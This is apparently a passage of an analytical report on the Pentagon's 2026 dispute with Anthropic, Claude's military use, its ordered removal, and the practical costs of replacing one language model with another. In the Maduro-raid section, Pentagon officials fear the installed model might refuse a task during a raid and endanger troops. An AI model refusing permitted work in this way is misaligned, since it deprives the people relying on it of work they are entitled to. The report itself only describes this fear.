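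In early January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. On 12 January he said in a speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Albergotti took this as a veiled reference to Anthropic. The Pentagon was therefore pressing its supplier to accept new terms or leave, though it still had no replacement ready for classified work.

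### The raid in Venezuela

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the operation who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it.

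Claude's role in the Maduro raid is unclear. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* says that the Wall Street Journal also reported Claude's use. According to the Journal, the military had access to Claude through Palantir, but the newspaper could not establish its exact role. Albergotti wrote that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. He thought it had played no meaningful part in seizing Maduro because the technology was not yet good enough.

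The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior defence official told Albergotti that someone from Anthropic had discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive during a regular check-in between the companies. The executive came away thinking Anthropic disapproved of its model's use, and told the Pentagon. Another official, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), said Anthropic had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied it might object because people had been shot.

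Anthropic called the account false. It said it had never discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, and that its conversations with industry partners had covered only routine technical matters. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. If so, the company had little reason to threaten anyone over the raid.

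The Pentagon's interpretation depends on officials' retelling of what one executive inferred from a conversation. On All-In, Michael said the question implied that using Claude in the raid might have broken Anthropic's terms. He went further with Pirate Wires, saying Anthropic was also implying that it might withdraw the software or add a restriction to stop an operation. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical conversation in which the raid came up. A question that was routine to the person asking could still have alarmed the person who heard it.

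Michael said he took the news to Hegseth and that it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership of the Pentagon". They saw that they might be, in his words, "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He worried that the software might go down or refuse a task during the next such raid and put troops at risk. He also feared that a rogue developer could tamper with the model.

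For a copy on an isolated network, a refusal by the model was the most realistic danger involving the supplier, because it could happen without any action by Anthropic. A tampered model would have had to arrive as a new version and pass testing first. Michael also said that Anthropic could change the installed model, but the court later found otherwise.

Michael gave this account in March 2026, days after the government ordered Claude's removal, so he had reason to stress the danger. But the senior official who spoke to Axios had already conceded in February, while the Pentagon was threatening to drop Anthropic, that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. That admission is more believable because it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position.

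### Was it a mistake regardless of the dispute?

In September 2026 Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said a sole model might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with an inferior tool (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

A better reason is that a hardware failure or a refusal comes without warning, and can happen even when the department and its supplier are on excellent terms. By contrast, a model usually falls behind over months, which leaves some time to bring in another.

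Relying on Claude was easier to defend in late 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier company to get its models onto the classified networks that Maven uses, so Maven's users would probably have had to wait for another model. By July 2025, however, Microsoft's OpenAI service had approval at every classification level, four companies had Pentagon contracts, and Palantir's commercial platform already worked with several models. The department then had nearly six months before the raid to start preparing a second model for Maven. If it had started then, it might not have finished in time, but it would have been closer to having a fallback.

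Whether a second model is worth the cost also depends on the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its model for reasons other than a dispute. Half of such losses would do damage if the team had no backup, but only one in fifty if it had a second model ready. The backup would lower the yearly risk of damage from 1.5 per cent to 0.06 per cent. If it cost $1 million a year to maintain, it would pay for itself only if the damage would otherwise cost more than

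$1 million ÷ (0.015 − 0.0006) ≈ $69 million.

A headquarters that warns of missile attacks could easily meet that threshold, but an office that summarises press reports probably would not. Michael's judgement is therefore sound for Maven, but not for every use of AI in the department. He told All-In that he wanted all the suppliers for now because he needed redundancy, but that two might be enough in the long run.

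## February to April 2026: removal ordered during a war

In February 2026 the Pentagon was still demanding to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic still insisted on its two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

The Pentagon said it planned neither. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, officials argued that the contract did not need to mention them because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and department policy already restricted autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations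 without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which a promise to obey the law would not prevent. He also objected that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons.

The two sides also disagreed about emergencies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to the limits on use. Anthropic said it had proposed contract language giving up any say over operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). If Michael's account is right, he had reason to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. But the limits were only contractual, so the installed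 model would have kept working without a call.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

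Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. The Pentagon had also offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic replied that the offer's legal wording would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

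### Stop at once, within six months

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, adding, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the same post, he gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, to allow "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service".

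The Pentagon could not switch Claude off that evening because it needed it. Several civilian agencies did switch it off within days, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later recorded. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know which of its work relied on the model.

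Under Trump's wording, other agencies could also have asked for the six months. Those that stopped immediately may have relied less on Claude, or their leaders may have been more eager to comply. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that the Pentagon got extra time because the technology was already part of military platforms. But neither post explained why the period was six months, so its length does not measure how dependent the Pentagon was. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) says Defense One had reported the day before that replacing Anthropic's tools might take several months or longer.

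Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out. The installed copy could keep running without the company's help, so the threat suggests that the government still wanted something more, most likely support from Anthropic's engineers and the right to keep using the model.

Talks continued after the orders. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation the same day, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March. A source told CBS News that the designation contained no timeline for removing Claude.

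### The memo of 6 March

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo. It reached senior leaders on 9 March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Press reports dated the memo 6 March, though the court gave the date as 5 March. It gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Counted from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September, six days after Hegseth's original six-month deadline. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a second memo, dated 2 April, moved the deadline again.

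The removal order covered systems including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Claude may have been in planning or analysis software used alongside these systems, or Davies may have listed them as a precaution, so their inclusion does not show that Claude was running in any of them or could launch anything.

*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the memo told officials to start the removal with systems that supported critical missions. That order makes sense if the main danger is a hostile supplier, because sabotage would do the most damage in those systems. Starting with routine work would be safer if the main danger is losing a tool in the middle of a mission, because officials could find the replacement's faults where they do little harm.

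Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work. The Pentagon's contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by day 180, so a company notified on the last permitted day would have had 150 days. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might struggle to confirm that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

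O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Lockheed Martin, one of the largest defence contractors, expected little trouble because none of its work relied on a single supplier of language models. The Pentagon's own classified networks, however, did rely on a single supplier.

Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". A request had to meet three conditions:

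- The work had to be mission-critical and directly support national security operations.
- It had to have "no viable alternative".
- The unit had to submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval.

The first condition rules out most office work. The second is harder to apply, because people can nearly always do a language model's work if they have more time. Analysts could read intelligence reports themselves and still finish a weekly summary on time, but a headquarters choosing targets every few hours might fall behind. Whether human labour counts as "viable" therefore depends on how long the mission can wait. The third condition presumably requires the unit to explain how it would limit the risk of keeping Claude, since that was the risk the memo described.

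The test also gives units a reason not to prepare and test a second model, since having a viable alternative would end their claim to an exemption. Davies could have countered this by requiring each risk mitigation plan to include a date for moving to another model.

Maven was a strong candidate for an exemption because it was in use in a war and no other language model was ready to replace Claude. Any nuclear or missile-defence system that relied on Claude was also a strong candidate. The systems that officials had to remove Claude from first were therefore also the most likely to qualify for more time.

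### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Two sources told CBS News that the US military had used Claude in the strikes, though it was not clear exactly how. A defence official told The Washington Times (2026) that Anthropic's models were helping with planning and support. A source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that its main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them.

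Official statements were vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a video that "advanced AI tools" were sifting through data in seconds, but did not name them. He also said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Newsday, 2026). In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed how long it would take to replace the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). His comments leave little doubt that the military was using Claude in the war.

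Some reports, as summarised by The Decoder, say that Maven as a whole did more than language work. The Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons, taking stock levels into account, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's summaries do not separate Claude's role from that of the rest of Maven.

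The best-known figures have the same problem. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired Navy admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said that the next strike could follow in under four hours and that AI was doing work that used to take days.

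Montgomery's figure gives a rough idea of the campaign's pace and how much would slow down if Maven failed. It does not show how many of the 1,000 targets Claude helped with, because he was talking about AI in general. CBS News did not say where he got the number. A target may have passed through computer vision, a database search, a language model and several people before anyone approved a strike. The number of potential targets also does not show whether the analysis was correct.

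Other evidence suggests that much of Maven's speed did not come from Claude. CSIS reports that Palantir lists generative AI as only one of the system's six basic capabilities. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most or all of those exercises took place before Claude reached the classified networks in November 2024. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such technology his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven can save a lot of that time just by putting the data on one map.

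Estimating Claude's share would require knowing how much of the total time goes on language work, which nobody has published. In an invented example, a target takes four hours of staff time with Claude's help, including half an hour of reading and summarising. If that part took five times as long without Claude, the total would rise to 6 hours (3.5 + 2.5), and the same staff would process about 670 targets a day instead of 1,000. If language work took up three of the four hours, the total would rise to 16 hours (1 + 15), and they would process 250. The fivefold factor comes from the unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

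### Was six months too long or too short?

The ban and the war together raised the question of why the military was using Claude in combat if it was too dangerous to keep. Nextgov noted on the day of the orders that Hegseth had not explained why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks for six more months. Responsible Statecraft made a similar point once the strikes had begun. Judge Rita Lin, who suspended the orders on 26 March, saw no urgency in the government's case, partly because the removal was due to take six months.

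The government never answered in detail. Hegseth's promise of a "seamless transition" implies that an orderly exit is safer than a sudden one, and the exemptions in Davies's memo rest on the same idea. This is sound as an argument about continuity. Ukrainian troops who lost Starlink without warning in 2022 could not see the enemy, and a headquarters that lost Claude on the first night of a war would have had no second model and little time to reassign people. Keeping Claude for a few months would be better if the chance of sabotage in that time was small.

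But the government did not describe the chance as small. In his 2 March memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If that danger was real, relying on Claude during the phase-out was especially risky, because Anthropic had just lost its government business and faced threats of prosecution. It is hard to see why a danger low enough to accept during a war would justify a designation meant for saboteurs.

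The government's best reply is that it could keep the version already installed and refuse any updates. The supplier could not tamper with a frozen copy, and distrust of future versions is a good reason to leave the supplier eventually. This reply makes the phase-out look sensible, but it weakens the case for the designation, because the Pentagon could have got the same result by ending the contract with six months' notice.

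In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its vendors. On 8 April the court declined to suspend a separate designation made under another statute, reasoning that it should not force the military to prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor" during a conflict. Hegseth had himself chosen to prolong those dealings, but a department can still bring forward an end date it set itself. Judge Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude either.

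Some critics thought the military should not have been using Claude in this way at all. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Center for Constitutional Rights and three other groups argued that people did not have enough time to check whether the targets Claude selected were lawful. If they are right, a phase-out that keeps up the pace of the strikes also prolongs the harm. Replacing Claude with an equally fast model would not meet their objection.

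### Offers of help and warnings of disruption

In his refusal of 26 February, Amodei promised that Anthropic would help the department move to another provider and keep its models available "for as long as required". On 5 March, with the war under way, he offered them to the military at "nominal cost", with continuing support from Anthropic's engineers. He said the company's priority was to keep troops from losing important tools during major combat.

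Anthropic had reasons to seem cooperative, since Trump had threatened it and it was about to sue. But Amodei had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help the Pentagon move off its models, before Trump ordered the move, so the offer was more than a response to the threat. In his statement of 26 February, he offered the models on the terms Anthropic had already proposed, which kept its two exceptions. By the company's account, these exceptions had not affected any mission so far (Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). On that evidence, accepting help would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, although it would have had to work for a while longer under limits it had rejected in principle.

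In March, 22 former senior officials and officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, a former head of the Coast Guard, and Michael Hayden, a retired general who had run the CIA. They argued mainly on legal grounds, accusing Hegseth of using national security powers as "retribution" against a company that had displeased him. They also warned that "sudden uncertainty" about such a widely used technology could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during ongoing operations. Newsday noted that the brief did not mention Iran. In April, former service secretaries argued before the appeals court that the designation weakened the military (MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026)).

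Their warning about uncertainty applies even if the model never stops working. A planning team told it will lose its tool in six months, unless a court ruling or a new contract preserves access, must decide whether to keep building on it. Ukraine faced a similar choice in March 2025, when it may have rationed munitions because it feared that American aid would not resume. The officers' experience makes the warning credible, but no public account shows that the ban harmed an operation in Iran.

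Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon and is a partner of Anthropic, told the California court that pausing the designation would allow a "more orderly transition". Without a pause, it argued, contractors would have to change their products immediately. Microsoft had a commercial interest in a delay, but its point about contractors was fair, because Davies's memo gave them a final deadline without supplying a replacement.

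Within hours of the orders against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Stanley said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations. The move therefore could not begin before the second half of April, leaving at most 138 of the memo's original 180 days to complete it.

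## Spring 2026: what has to be rebuilt when one model replaces another

Installing a different model is the quick part of replacing Claude. Scientific American reported in March 2026 that it takes minutes, and quoted a source close to Palantir as saying, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." But a month earlier, a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

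Both descriptions can be right. An engineer loads the new weights onto the host's processors and changes a setting so that the application sends its prompts to the new model. The new model then answers every question, but it takes months to find out whether the answers are as good as before and to repair whatever relied on Claude's particular way of answering.

Even installation is quick only if the existing host can run the new model. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) cites a defence official who said Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on networks powered by AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's warfighting cloud. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's. Switching to either company's model could therefore mean changing the host as well.

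People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models. They would need to work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. The department did not know how much work this would involve, and was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

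### Prompts written for one model

Two models can respond differently to the same instruction. One may fill in a step that the user left out, while the other follows the instruction literally. Developers adjust a prompt's wording by trial and error until the model does what they want, so the finished prompt contains many small decisions that suit one model.

Tursio, a company whose search software turns plain English questions into database queries, had to replace its model twice after OpenAI announced retirements. It had a year's notice the first time and three months the second. According to *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), the company's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for. When the company ran the same prompts on newer models, they passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview.

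GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and inferred less. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", it could leave out the command that sorts the results. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the next program could not read. The engineers wrote longer prompts that specified the brackets and commas in the answer and what to return if there was nothing to extract. GPT-4.1 passed every test with these prompts.

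Tursio had stabilised its prompts for the old model, so that model's perfect score doesn't show it was the better one. The result does show that switching to a newer model can break a small share of tasks, and that rewriting the prompts can repair them. But Tursio could detect these failures only because it already had a large set of tests. It then compiled another 110 test questions from customers' real work, which still needed checking by hand. A military unit without such tests would first have to write them, using people cleared to read the classified material.

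Tursio stayed with one supplier, but prompts also often work on models from other companies, though tuning a prompt for one model does not reliably help on another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that prompts tuned on one model for solving chess puzzles raised another model's score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that, across 11 models and 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average compared with the receiving model's usual prompt. About one answer in ten changed.

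An average can also hide a complete failure. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened prompts for each of six models and tested them on the other five. Most still worked, but one failed on all five. After a switch, an office with twenty prompts can check each by hand, but a system with tens of thousands of users, such as Maven, needs automated tests.

### Workflows with many steps

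Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 4 March). Reuters could not establish how long this would take.

Workflows are harder to move to a new model than single prompts because other programs read the model's output. If the new model starts its answer with a polite sentence, a person will barely notice, but a program written to read a list of coordinates may stop or store the sentence as a coordinate.

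Such changes happen even between models from the same company. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven versions of Claude, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed mostly stable, but output in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, changed more. One version wrapped its answers in extra labels, another wrote in the wrong programming language, and some added explanations when the prompt asked only for code. The test was small, and the researchers ran it by hand on a public website where the models may change without notice, so it can't show how often this would happen on a military network. The results do suggest checking output format first when a model is replaced.

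Errors also add up when a workflow calls the model many times. A single question to Tursio's software triggers 33 calls on average. If each call has a chance q of a new fault, the faults are independent, and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a spoiled result is

1 − (1 − q)³³.

This comes to 3.2 per cent when q is 0.1 per cent, and 28 per cent when q is 1 per cent. A fault too rare to notice in a chat window can therefore make a long workflow unusable.

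A better model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the old model handles 900 of 1,000 reports correctly and the new one 920. The new model may have fixed 70 reports and broken 50 that used to be right, and users who trusted those 50 have no reason to look at them again. Researchers call these cases negative flips, and measure their rate as

NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the questions that small open models answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points across five updates. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. In another test, an older model correctly named the blue whale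 as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu looked for a sign that would predict the flips. The new model's own confidence worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions but less well for harder mathematics and code, and no sign worked best everywhere. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, which clearly helped in one of the three cases they highlighted. A ban on the old model would prevent sending any requests back to it. Large frontier models may flip less often, but Sheng and Lu studied updates within a family of models, and a change of supplier could well cause more flips.

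The new model also has to continue conversations already under way, working from text that the old one wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by having one model handle all but the last turn of a conversation and another handle the last. It compared the results with the second model's performance when that model had written the whole conversation itself. The study used nine models and 200 conversations in each of two tests. On the test of following instructions, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13.

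About a quarter of the 72 pairings in each test showed a statistically significant effect, where chance alone would produce about four. Some switches helped. In one test, the small GPT-5-nano did much better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it copied the format of the earlier answers. In the other test, models sometimes stuck to their predecessor's answers even though they still had the source text. Users can avoid most of these effects by starting a new conversation after the switch, but they lose the context they had built up.

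### Agents and their instructions

Pentagon developers told Reuters that moving to new AI agents would mean losing the ones they had created to sift through vast amounts of data (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*, 19 March). How much they would lose depends on what an agent consists of. Besides the model, an agent has a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls when it stops. Many agents also have written procedures, often called skills.

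The harness can stay, but a new model may do better or worse in it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8 percentage points, while five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 4.9. Most of these results came from single runs, and a group of twelve will usually have a wider range than a group of five. Still, the results suggest that changing the model affects performance more than changing the harness.

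In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the choice of harness changed the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A harness that suits Claude could therefore waste a lot of computing power with another model. This waste matters more on a classified network, where operators can't simply rent more processors from the public cloud.

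Suppliers can make their models easier to switch to. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model on many kinds of tools and formats and then tested it in eight set-ups, including Claude Code. Its own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), says the model's abilities carried over well between the set-ups.

Written skills often still work when one model replaces another. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), one model succeeded at its first attempt on 12 per cent of simulated robot tasks without skills, and on 42 to 66 per cent with skills that other models had written. On a real robot, success rose from 13 to 70 per cent, though over only 30 trials. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports uneven gains from one package of skills built on a single model. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points on a test of retail customer service but only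 one point on an airline version, where it already scored close to 90 per cent.

These comparisons are with having no skills, so they don't show that an agent works as well after a move as before. *SkillAdam* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Skills tuned on GPT-5.5 kept between 76 and 81 per cent of their score when researchers moved them unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini. Part of the drop must come from the second model being smaller, so the loss from the move itself was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

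*WikiSkill* (2026) gives the most useful explanation of why results vary. It finds that skills describing a general procedure transfer well, but skills that work around one model's weaknesses can make another model worse. An instruction to check the ship's name against the port register would help any model, while an instruction to ask for the date twice, because the first answer is often wrong, might only confuse a model that gets it right the first time. A developer who can tell these two kinds of skill apart can keep much of an agent when the model changes, but many will not have recorded why they added each instruction.

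### Software written with Claude Code

Several people told Reuters that staff across the Pentagon used Claude Code to write software. Removing the tool slows new work and repairs, but the programs it produced are ordinary code and keep running unless they send requests to Claude.

Palantir's engineers can still read and change the parts of Maven built with Claude Code, but the engineers who know that code best may have relied on the tool to navigate it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon also wanted contractors to replace code the tool had already written.

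DeepSeek's test shows that Claude Code can work with another company's model. The Pentagon's developers still needed a different coding tool, because the ban covered all of Anthropic's products. They had to learn new commands and habits.

### How long approval takes

After the repairs, officials still have to approve the changed system before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. He told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. This is one executive's estimate, and it refers to replacing a whole system. Certifying a new model inside an approved system, on the same host, should take less time. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

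In February, Defense One's sources estimated that it could take three months or longer for the military to have a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks again, and twelve months or longer to replace what Claude did there. The difference between the estimates leaves time for the rebuilding and testing that follow installation.

Davies's memo allowed 180 days, half the lower end of Saunders's range. If Saunders was right, officials would have had to speed up approvals, grant many exemptions or leave some work without a model. But according to Vincent, the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October, much sooner than Saunders had estimated.

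### March 2026: working by hand and waiting

Some users returned to older methods as the orders reached them. An official told Reuters that staff now did some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. An analyst can ask a language model a question in one sentence, but using a spreadsheet means knowing which column holds the answer, building the right filter and repeating the process for every file. Each question takes longer, so people will probably ask fewer.

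A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. This made sense for someone with a deadline that week, but each new workflow was one more that someone would later have to rebuild. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months were up.

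Contractors faced a similar choice between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them bring it back. Keeping the old prompts and test results takes little effort and helps in both cases, since engineers can use them to check the new model's answers. Waiting without preparing is riskier, because it saves work only if the ban ends.

All of this comes from people who spoke to Reuters, most of them anonymously, and users annoyed at losing Claude had more reason to talk than those who didn't mind. One contractor, who offered no test results, called Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Reuters also found staff who were complying, if only because "no one wants to end their career over this." The reports are good evidence that the change disrupted some offices, but they are a weak basis for estimating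 how many.

### Familiar errors and new ones

Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early in the transition. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

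An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two models each make an error in 5 per cent of 1,000 reports a day, which is 50 errors. Users catch 80 per cent of the old model's errors, because they know them, but only 40 per cent of the new model's. The number they miss each day is

reports × error rate × (1 − share caught).

The old model leads to 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 missed errors and the new one to 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30, although the two would score the same on an accuracy test. To get back to 10 with the same users, the new model would have to make errors in fewer than 1.7 per cent of its reports.

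Users miss fewer errors as they learn the new model. If the share they caught rose by ten percentage points each week, it would be back at 80 per cent in the fifth week. By then they would have missed about 350 more errors than usual.

The example may be exaggerated, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

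If users already know 60 per cent of the new model's errors from the old one and still catch 80 per cent of those, they would miss 6 familiar errors and 12 new ones a day, a total of 18 instead of 30. But the overlap may be smaller in real work, because there are many more ways to get a summary of an intelligence report wrong than a multiple-choice question.

Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another during a transition, so people still have to do some of the checking. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions about Colombian law correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

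How well people judge advice from an AI system depends on who they are. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Cadets had a few seconds to view each picture and answer. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what the survey described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

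When the pictures were clear enough for participants to check for themselves, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the study can't prove it, and the two groups took the test three years apart.

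Other research also suggests that experts are better at resisting bad advice. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in.

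AI can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement because the AI was wrong. In 29 others, the AI helped them correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but their errors became larger. A targeting team in a war is likely to have less time than a pathologist.

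The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favorably. Someone who has to open the source document to check a summary will do so less often than someone who sees both on one screen.

Users can also trust a new model too little. Kahn and colleagues found that participants in both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although the study could not separate those who distrusted the machine from those who were confident in their own first answer. Analysts who resent losing Claude might ignore a replacement even when it is right. In the same study, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey told them the adviser had been extensively tested. Giving users the new model's test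 results, including its typical mistakes, could help them decide when to rely on it.

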